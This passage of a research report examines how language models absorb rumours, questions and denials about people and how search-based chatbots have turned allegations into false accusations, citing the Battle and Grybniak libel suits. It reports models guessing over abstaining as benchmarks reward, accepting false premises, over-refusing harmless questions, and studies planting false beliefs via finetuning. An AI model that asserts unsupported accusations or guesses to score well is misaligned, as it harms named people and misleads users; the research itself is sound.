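In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how models interpret phrases such as "probable" and "highly unlikely". They asked 94 people and ten models how sure a speaker was, using sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers more closely than the average person did. These models could evidently distinguish a firm claim from a tentative one and attribute the doubt to the speaker.

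Prior knowledge interfered with the models' ability to judge how certain a speaker was. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with general-knowledge statements that were plainly true or false. The six best models rated the speaker's certainty an average of 7 points out of 100 lower for false statements than for true ones, although the uncertainty was expressed in the same words. For the word "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a headline for a passage in which scientists thought it "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and it removed the doubt by writing that the scientists "conclude" this. ChatGPT kept the headline tentative for a similar passage about a supposed link between vaccines and autism.

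If the same holds for people, what a model has already learned about Ellison could affect how it interprets a new article about her. If it strongly associates her name with bribery, it might treat "possibly took bribes" as a more confident accusation than the journalist intended.

A rumour is often a report of what somebody believes, and models also have some trouble with those. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked 15 models simple questions such as "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", where *p* was a true or false statement. The answer is always yes. When *p* was false, the models answered correctly 80.7% of the time about a third person like James but only 54.4% of the time about the user's own belief. So the models sometimes confused whether a claim was true with whether somebody believed it. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier,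 and newer ones may have improved.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim more often when its source was described as more accurate. The effect varies greatly between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's open model Gemma followed wrong hints 1.3% of the time when the prompt described their source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. A Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

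A low reliability rating does not always stop a claim from influencing a model. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models still shifted towards a predictor's answer when the prompt said the predictor was 0% accurate. Models also overlook problems that they can find when asked. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) showed six models a claim with impossible statistics. All six criticised it when they saw it alone, though they criticised valid claims too. When it appeared among four sources, they usually treated the precise numbers as a sign of credibility. This resembles the ignored disclaimers, except that the models made this mistake while reading the sources, not during training.

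Even so, a model that reads a claim in its prompt behaves differently from one trained on it. Slocum and colleagues also tried to plant their false facts with persuasive system prompts alone. The model used the claims in related tasks, but often dropped them when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), making facts in a prompt behave more like learned ones took finetuning a model on documents about many different facts, each document with its fact stated at the top. The resulting models came close to the results of synthetic document finetuning on some tests and fell short on others.

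A developer therefore can't show that a model handles rumours safely by giving it a rumour and asking what the text claims. The Llama model would have passed such a test on the documents that misled it in training. Writing hedged statements is a further skill. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) found that models' use of hedging expressions was limited and unreliable.

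### Whether models learn which sources to trust

On a more optimistic view of training, a model might learn to absorb more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous message board, because the encyclopedia's statements are more useful for predicting other texts. If so, gossip would do less damage than its volume suggests.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found such an effect under artificial conditions. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings of letters, then finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

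1. In the first stage, the model saw definitions linking each string to a person, for example one that meant "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags. Separate questions and answers about "xyz" always agreed with the definition if it had the first tag and never agreed if it had the second.
2. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, again with both tags, but no questions or answers about them.

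Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model must have learned in the first stage to learn more from one source than from the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable a source is by working out what would best explain the answers it has seen.

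The effect was small, however, and the model still learned some false definitions from the unreliable source, even though the answers in the same training data contradicted them. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on strings with a false definition than on strings with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this probably happened because the string and the name appeared next to each other, which is the same kind of association that links a reporter to a crime. On one test, a tag the model had never seen also worked better than the reliable one, which they could not explain.

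Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came closer to ordinary web text and to claims about people. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a social media post another. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each version 50% of the time. This one favoured the newspaper version over the social media version 60.7% of the time, and over a version in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. Among models of different sizes from one family, the larger ones favoured newspaper style more strongly.

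Li and colleagues think that models prefer text with features that usually accompany agreement with other texts. They tested this by inventing newspaper names and controlling how often each newspaper's facts matched the other training texts. The model came to prefer the newspapers that usually agreed with the majority, even on people about whom there was no majority account. This preference could protect somebody whose life is well documented, but it would also favour a false story that many sites repeat, because the model responds to agreement and has no separate way to check the truth.

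Slocum and colleagues found little sign of source preference in their setting. They rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody in particular, and belief hardly changed. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and supported the claim directly.

These results are compatible if a model's preference for some sources matters mainly when texts conflict. In the biography experiment, the texts gave two versions of each fact, and their style influenced which version the model favoured. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim. A rumour about a private person often goes uncontradicted too, because nobody has written an article stating that this person did not commit the offence. Learned trust in certain sources would then do little for the people who most need protection.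 Even for well-known people, a preference of about 60% for newspapers means the model still favours the social media version in roughly four cases out of ten.

### Rumour, hypothetical, fiction and denial

These experiments cover the different forms of unasserted claim very unevenly.

Rumour has been studied more than hypotheticals, questions or disclaimers, but mostly with texts that state the rumour as fact. The Facebook posts about arson and the social media biographies both did this, so they show what a model learns from informal sources but not what it learns from "people are saying that Ellison took bribes". The accurate police wording in the bushfire experiment included the word "alleged", and some models reproduced it. But that experiment changed "alleged" and "charged" together, so it can't show the effect of either word alone. A test of hedging would keep the accusation fixed and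 add or remove only the hedge.

The nearest evidence on hypotheticals comes from the instruction to pretend, which suggests that a frame can keep a claim out of a model's ordinary answers if the model has to adopt that frame as it produces the text. A "what if" thread gives no such instruction. Slocum and colleagues found a hint that models keep track of hypotheticals internally. One feature that helped their strict probe detect planted falsehoods also responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented the planted claims as somewhat hypothetical even while asserting them. But the researchers warn that such features may reflect quirks of the synthetic documents, and they did not test what a model learns from training on hypotheticals.

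Researchers have tested only the style of fiction. The novel-like biographies opened with phrases such as "Once upon a time" and then stated where a person was born and studied. Llama 2 learned from them more slowly than from newspaper text, and favoured them in 36.1% of cases where the two directly conflicted. Satire and fan fiction about real people may also include absurd events. The results on egregious claims suggest that a model would resist an absurd story better than a realistic one, so a novel in which a real minister takes a bribe may be riskier than one in which the minister turns into a lizard.

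Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small additional experiment on denials, replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on whom a string stood for, but not when tested on attributes such as the country where the person had lived. The "not" therefore weakened the direct link between string and person but did not clearly stop the model from using that link to answer related questions. Zhang and colleagues' test with invented capitals also showed that a model can largely ignore a "not". Neither experiment used accusations. The denials that matter most, such as "the inquiry cleared Ellison of bribery", also contain information that a bare "not" lacks, and a model could learn that information instead.

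### Questions, and how to test them

Newspapers have long used questions to hint at claims they can't support. Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981), in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, showed people headlines that linked political candidates to wrongdoing, asked whether there was a link, denied one or were neutral. The questions left readers with nearly as bad an impression of the candidates as the assertions did. The denials did less harm, but still left a worse impression than the neutral headlines.

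The study is evidence about people, who may take a question as an accusation for reasons that don't apply to a model. Readers may assume, for example, that an editor would not ask without grounds. The study still matters for training data, because these readers may write posts that state the accusation.

A brief search found no controlled test of what language models learn from questions about named people. Graf and colleagues' experiment with brands came closest, but in that experiment a reply always confirmed what the questioner had heard. A suitable test could use 240 invented people, so that no model has already been trained on text about them and no real person is harmed. The researchers would first write a few neutral biographical texts about each person, then randomly assign 40 people to each of six conditions.

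| Condition | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "Ellison took bribes." | To see how strongly plain assertion teaches the claim |
| Open question | "Did Ellison take bribes?" | To measure the effect of asking |
| Answered question | "Did Ellison take bribes? No, the inquiry cleared her." | To see whether an answer undoes that effect |
| Denial | "Ellison did not take bribes." | To separate the denial from the question before it |
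| Accusation of someone else | "Ellison questioned a mayor who took bribes." | To measure the effect of nearby words alone |
| Neutral | "Ellison opened the new library." | To see how often the model accuses people anyway |

The texts would need the same length, the same variety of wording and, except in the neutral condition, the same number of mentions of the accusation. Over six training runs, each name would appear in all six conditions, in case some names sound more suspicious than others. The researchers would mix the texts with ordinary web pages and vary the number of documents per person from ten to 10,000, since Slocum and colleagues saw belief appear only with thousands of documents.

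Following the definition of model belief, the researchers would ask about each person in several wordings, give the model a related task such as shortlisting candidates for town treasurer, and challenge any accusation it made. People who don't know the conditions would label the answers, distinguishing "Ellison took bribes" from "some people have asked whether Ellison took bribes". The second answer may still hurt her, but it reports the source correctly. For comparison, the researchers would give the original model the same texts in its prompt to see whether it can read the question properly.

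The main result could be a single ratio:

`R = (B_question − B_neutral) / (B_statement − B_neutral)`

Here *B* is the share of people in a condition about whom the model asserts the accusation. *R* is 0 if open questions raise that share no higher than neutral texts do, and 1 if they raise it as much as statements do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model accuses 60% of people after statements, 18% after open questions and 4% after neutral texts. Then *R* is (18 − 4)/(60 − 4), or 0.25, so questions have a quarter of the effect of statements. The ratio means little at doses so low that even statements have no effect, because its denominator is then close to zero.

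If the condition in which someone else took the bribes produced as many false accusations as the open question, the cause would probably be that Ellison's name appeared near the accusation, and rewording headlines would not help much. If the open question produced more, the model would be treating a question about Ellison as evidence against her.

Invented people have no reputation that could make an accusation seem more or less likely. To test the effect of reputation, researchers could repeat the test with harmless claims about real public figures, such as a claim that a golfer turned down a contract, and compare claims to which the model assigned a high probability beforehand with those to which it assigned a low one.

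## Why a model answers about a person it barely knows

Developers train chat models to decline questions they lack the information to answer, so somebody who asks about an obscure councillor should get some version of "I don't know". Whether the model declines depends partly on a crude test of whether the name is familiar.

### The signal that a name is familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for details recorded there about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

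They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal state at one token into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

`s_known = f_known − f_unknown`

Here *f* is the share of names on which the feature was active. A score near 1 means the feature is active on almost all known names and hardly any unknown ones. The best features were in the middle layers, and the same ones distinguished known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs. One feature for unknown names was active on Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

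To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers raised their activity while asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time, and it also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Raising the known-name feature had a weaker effect overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model so it could not produce the main unknown-name signal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

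The features were already in the model before chat finetuning, so finetuning probably linked refusal to a signal built during pretraining. The signal also affects recall. Geva and colleagues described attention heads that extract details from a name. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to familiar names too.

Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for reading the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

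*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied with an apology that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in any chat, and to features that respond to unfamiliar names. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

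When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that other parts of the model also help determine whether it answers. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

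### When a little familiarity is worse than none

The signal can also be wrong without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous member of their own team, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

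Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, since the wrong paper was at least in his field. The model had learned enough about him to make a plausible guess but not to answer the question.

A name that appears a few times in gossip could cause the same trouble. Suppose the only pages about Mara Ellison, the invented councillor, are some forum posts speculating that she took bribes. Those posts might make her name familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal. Once the model starts to answer, the words most closely tied to her name are the ones in the accusation. The model would be more likely to decline if nobody had ever written about her, and it would have something else to report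 if thousands of pages described her career.

None of these studies measured how many mentions of a person it takes to switch off the refusal. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names that fell between known and unknown, where one would expect this problem. Obscurity also doesn't reliably protect people. ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. A plumber called Michael Jordan would presumably trigger the same signal as the basketball player.

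Gemma has another signal that seems to track doubt about a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that a chat model had chosen to answer and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature could tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary web text, this feature responded to statements saying, for example, that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". A model can therefore answer a question even when its internal features contain a usable sign of doubt.

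### What facts seen only once predict

A model trained only on true statements would still invent some facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a model invents certain facts after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their main example is birthdays, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts.

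The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of statements in the corpus that are the only one of their kind. Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements. Five give a film star's birthday, three give a footballer's, and two give the birthdays of two different private people. The singleton rate is then 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how likely the next statement is to be about somebody not yet in the corpus.

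A base model, which has only been through pretraining, learns to mention birthdays about as often as real text does, including the birthdays of people who don't appear in its training corpus. It has no information about those dates, so the ones it produces are nearly always wrong. The errors the theorem predicts therefore come from birthdays missing from the corpus, and the number of birthdays that appear once gives an estimate of how many are missing.

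Kalai and colleagues' version of the limit holds with a probability of at least 99%:

`error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

Here *sr* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20% and a made-up total of 100 million birthday statements, the formula gives

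0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − *δ* = 0.18 − *δ*

A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time, if people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. The researchers also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so this lower limit could not be much higher.

If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. The *δ* in the formula measures how far the model is from a weaker form of calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text made up of answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because if the two shares differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

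One can use a model to classify statements as valid or invalid by checking whether it gives each a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this classification, less some small corrections. No classifier can tell a person's true birthday from a false one without having seen it, so a calibrated model can't avoid writing false birthdays.

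### What the limit does not imply

The theorem applies to base models that are well calibrated, and later training can change their calibration, so it does not make false statements about people inevitable in a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that answered from a fixed database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would make no such errors. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, although a model may get those wrong for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

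The theorem assumes that the corpus contains no errors. Real corpora contain rumours that people have stated as fact, and a model can copy these falsehoods in addition to producing the ones the theorem predicts.

The birthday formula also fits accusations badly. "Did Mara Ellison take bribes?" has only one wrong answer, so *E* is 1, the second term is 2, and the lower limit on the error rate falls below zero. The formula then allows any error rate, including zero. A criminal record is also not arbitrary in the way a birthday is. Most people do not have one, so a model that assumed innocence would usually be right. A company could not use this theorem to show that a particular false accusation was unavoidable.

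### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, compared with zero for "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

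Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

`p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)`

The expected score is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the random birthday guess has an expected score of about −9. The researchers want this rule in the main tests that developers compete on, because another specialised hallucination test would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

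Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They did not train the same model under both grading rules, so it remains unclear how much of the guessing in released models comes from the tests.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same criticism when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The model declined most of the rest.

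In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model reason for longer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers among the other 40 at a rate of 59%, and one or two at a rate of 4%.

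The differences suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without a loss of accuracy. It rose somewhat in GPT-6.2. The incentive has also changed a little. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, and avoiding hallucination another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

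Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page describes the test as covering "economically relevant domains", so it is not about people in particular. The hallucination rate is still more relevant to private individuals than the accuracy score, because a model without search can't correctly answer most detailed questions about them. But a model may well be more careful with accusations than with facts about business or medicine, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not mean that it would invent a crime for 59% of the private individuals it is asked about.

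### Questions that assume the accusation

A user can make a false answer more likely by building an accusation into the question. The question "Which crimes was Mara Ellison convicted of?" presupposes a conviction. In ordinary text, a list of crimes is a natural continuation, because people seldom ask this about someone who has never been on trial. If she has no convictions, a model has to reject the premise to answer well.

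Models usually correct a false claim when they can recognise it and the question is asked on its own. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested what happens when the same claim comes with an ordinary task. They wrote 300 requests with false premises, such as one for a summary of Elon Musk's educational philosophy as president of Stanford, a post he has never held. They then added details that users often give, such as that the user is a student writing a thesis who wants 50 words in a certain format and no extra explanation.

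The researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and used a severe standard, counting a correction as suppressed if the model accepted the premise without any hedge in even one version. A separate test, apparently with one full task request for each claim, better indicates what a single user would see.

| Model | Corrected the bare claim | Accepted it in at least one of up to ten tasks, having corrected it before | Accepted it in the separate test |
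|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

Small additions to a request made models more likely to accept the false claims. A length limit alone raised DeepSeek's acceptance rate from 3.3% to 24.7%. Instructions not to check had a much larger effect. GPT-5.1 accepted 61.0% of the claims when told there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when asked to state the claim as fact without caveats. An openly hostile order to ignore all safety guidelines lowered its rate to 38.0%, perhaps because the order triggered its safety training. So a recruiter who innocently asks for "50 words on Ellison's bribery conviction, no disclaimers" might get a worse answer than someone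 who is plainly trying to misuse the model.

Chen and colleagues believe that the models register the error but fail to act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the words of the false claim were about equally surprising to the model with and without the task, but the early layers gave them only about 60% as much attention when the task was present. The surprise result is weaker evidence than it looks, because identical words would probably be about equally surprising anyway. *Abstention Geometry*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B, gives Chen and colleagues' view some support by reporting that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline to answer.

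Telling Qwen3.5-9B to check facts helped only a little. It corrected 20.5% of the claims it had previously left unchallenged. Adding a "correction" direction to the model's internal state raised this to 58.2%, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

None of Chen and colleagues' examples accuses anyone of a crime. The closest category is false identity, which includes the Musk example, and Qwen3.5-9B accepted 35.5% of those premises. All these figures also concern claims that the models could identify as false. A model was probably never trained on a statement that Mara Ellison has no convictions, so it would have to detect that it has no evidence of any. That is probably harder, particularly if gossip has already linked her name to bribery.

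### A test with private individuals

The tests of the open Apertus model described earlier included a loaded question of this kind, about an invented lawsuit. The tests were run in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit except in Serbian. It also usually refused to describe private individuals. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on Apertus 1.5, that they chose Serbian because it has comparatively little training text and a different alphabet.

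The team checked the descriptions for biographies accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. When the model did write something, it added a disclaimer or wrote too vaguely to identify a real person. Results varied a lot between languages and between names. The report gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often the Serbian answers were wrong or which kinds of names caused problems. The team judged the model better than other common open models and went ahead with the release.

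General caution may explain part of the good result. On a set of supposedly harmless questions that sound harmful, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first round of finetuning to 81.5% in the released version. Some of those questions do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. A model that refuses so readily may decline to describe a private person even if it hasn't recognised that it knows nothing about them.

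The model also failed in Serbian on topics other than lawsuits. When the testers asked health questions that assumed a harmful belief, the model warned the user in every language except Serbian. It also refused fewer questions about weapons in Serbian. This suggests that finetuning that teaches a model to challenge a premise carries over poorly to languages with little text.

The familiarity signal might add to the problem. Ferrando and colleagues tested only English, but *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that several languages share features for known names. In Arabic, the same model recognised the Eiffel Tower but confidently placed it in Dubai. If Apertus works similarly, recognising a name from English pages could stop it from saying "I don't know" in Serbian, where it is less able to recall what those pages said.

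## How search-based answers turn allegations into facts

Developers can let a model look up people it has learned little about. All the major chatbots can now search the web, and Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results. The model then has real pages about the person in its input. These often include the word "alleged" or the middle name that a careful reader would rely on, but the model can still leave both out of its answer.

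### From the question to the links

Suppose a user asks about an invented councillor, "Is it true that Mara Ellison took bribes?" The system first turns this into search terms, perhaps "Mara Ellison bribes", which no longer form a question and favour pages about bribery over pages about anything else she has done. Sometimes the search engine suggests the accusation. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that in the Munich case about AI Overviews, Google's autocomplete offered "scam" after a publisher's name, and the overview wrongly confirmed the accusation because it had confused the publisher with other companies.

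The search engine then chooses pages that match the terms. A page about Marah Ellison, who went to prison for bribery in another city, may match very well, so the model's input can mix facts about two women. Epistemic markers can also disappear at this stage. Many systems give the model short passages instead of whole pages, and a passage might begin "She took €4,000 from a builder in March" but leave out the words "prosecutors allege" from two sentences earlier. With satire, the only marker may be the name of the publication. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) recall in *The SMeL Test* that AI Overviews once advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the system treated Reddit jokes and articles from the satirical site The Onion as factual.

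Next, the model writes a summary, which has to be shorter than its sources. It can easily drop "according to the prosecutor", or a later sentence reporting that a judge dismissed the charge, because the text still reads well without them. Browning (2026), in a law review article on chatbots and libel, calls the second kind of cut "libel by omission", meaning that everything in the text is true but a missing fact changes what it conveys. The summary can also merge two people into one. If the model writes "Ellison" for both women, the reader can't tell from the answer that there were two.

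Last, the system shows links, which don't always support the answer, though readers may reasonably assume they do. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly said the state's attorney general had sued the company. The company denies there was any such lawsuit and, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, alleges that none of the linked sites had reported one.

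### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle is an aviation lecturer and US Air Force veteran who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. In May 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he found that Microsoft's Bing was confusing him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been sentenced for conspiracy after trying to join the Taliban. Browning reproduces Bing's text from the lecturer's complaint. The text began by correctly describing his company, teaching post and degrees. The next sentence began "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" and went on to describe the other man's crimes. Each sentence was true of one of the men, but the word "However" and the shared surname made the second sentence falsely accuse the lecturer.

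The text also linked to the Wikipedia page of Jeffrey Leon Battle, which showed the different spelling and the middle name. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written widely on libel by AI, discusses the case on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Large Libel Models*. He contrasts Bing's answer, which combined the material about both men, with an ordinary search, which might list separate stories about a Jeffery and a Jeffrey and so let the reader notice that they are different people.

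Battle reported the error through Microsoft's form, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. According to his complaint, the results disappeared several times but came back under other addresses or in other places. A lawyer sent Microsoft a formal demand on 23 June. After the deadline in the demand passed, Battle sued in federal court in Maryland on 7 July 2023, representing himself. He asked for $25 million in actual damages plus punitive damages, and said that he had stopped marketing his book and that his family needed to move.

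No court has decided whether Bing defamed Battle. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled only on where the dispute should be heard. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. The terms for account holders cover Bing and Copilot, and they require people to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Microsoft presented evidence that he had accepted the latest version by clicking "Next" in October 2023, three months after he sued. Battle objected that the company had introduced new arbitration terms after his complaint. Griggsby found no evidence of fraud and noted that the August 2022 terms contained essentially the same clause. On 23 October 2024, she sent all his claims to arbitration and paused the lawsuit. Arbitration is usually private, and no outcome appears to be public.

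The ruling depended on Battle's Microsoft account, which had nothing to do with how Bing described him. Someone who had never agreed to Microsoft's terms could presumably have kept the case in court.

### An allegation reported as a ruling

Sergii Grybniak complains of a much smaller change to the sources. In January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sued him and his company Opporty over an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens, that had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. The SEC's notice, *Sergii "Sergey" Grybniak, Opporty International, Inc., and Clever Solution Inc* (2020), had the headline "SEC Charges Founder of Purported Blockchain Marketplace for Fraudulent ICO". The words "as alleged" appeared only in the body, so a system that gave weight to headlines would lose them.

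The SEC's *Sergii “Sergey” Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025) describes how different parts of its case ended with different outcomes. An accurate summary would have to distinguish between them.

| Claim about Grybniak | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| He sold the tokens without the required registration | The court found this in September 2024 |
| He misled investors, for example about how many users Opporty had | The SEC alleged this, and he settled without admitting or denying it |
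| A court found that he committed fraud | No court did |

The court had declined to decide the fraud claims without a trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and they settled before any trial. The final judgment of February 2025 required Grybniak to pay a $100,000 penalty. A careless summariser could misread even that judgment, because one paragraph treats the SEC's allegations as "true and admitted", but solely for deciding whether he could escape the debt in bankruptcy.

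In 2026 Grybniak sued Google and the companies behind X and its chatbot Grok. Volokh's post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out the allegations. One AI answer allegedly said that Grybniak had been "legally held responsible" by court rulings for misrepresentations and deceptive conduct. Grok allegedly answered that, according to both the SEC and a federal court ruling, he had committed securities fraud. Volokh thinks the reference to the SEC is accurate but the one to the court appears to be wrong. Grybniak says the answers continued after he told the companies about the errors. He also argues that the provisions under which he settled cover registration and negligence and don't require an intent to deceive.

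These remain allegations. As of mid-November 2026, *Large Libel Models*, Reason's running list of Volokh's posts on such cases, showed no ruling in either suit.

Volokh counts these suits as the eighth and ninth libel claims over AI output in US courts, and he considers them different, at least in degree, from the earlier ones. Some plaintiffs have complained of outright invention, as in Keene v. Google, where Jimmy Keene alleges that Google's AI falsely called him a convicted murderer. Battle complained that Bing had merged two unrelated documents. Grybniak complains that the systems overstated the contents of real documents about him, and Volokh points out that people often sue newspapers for the same thing.

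The distinction also matters for catching the errors automatically. A program that compared Grok's alleged answer with the SEC's release could find the mistake, but only if it checked who had made the accusation. If it checked only whether the release connects Grybniak with fraud, the answer would pass. Bing's text, like the merged biographies described earlier, would pass a sentence-by-sentence check, so the program would have to establish whether both pages were about the same man. An invented accusation is easier to detect because no page supports it.

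### Telling a model to ignore bad sources

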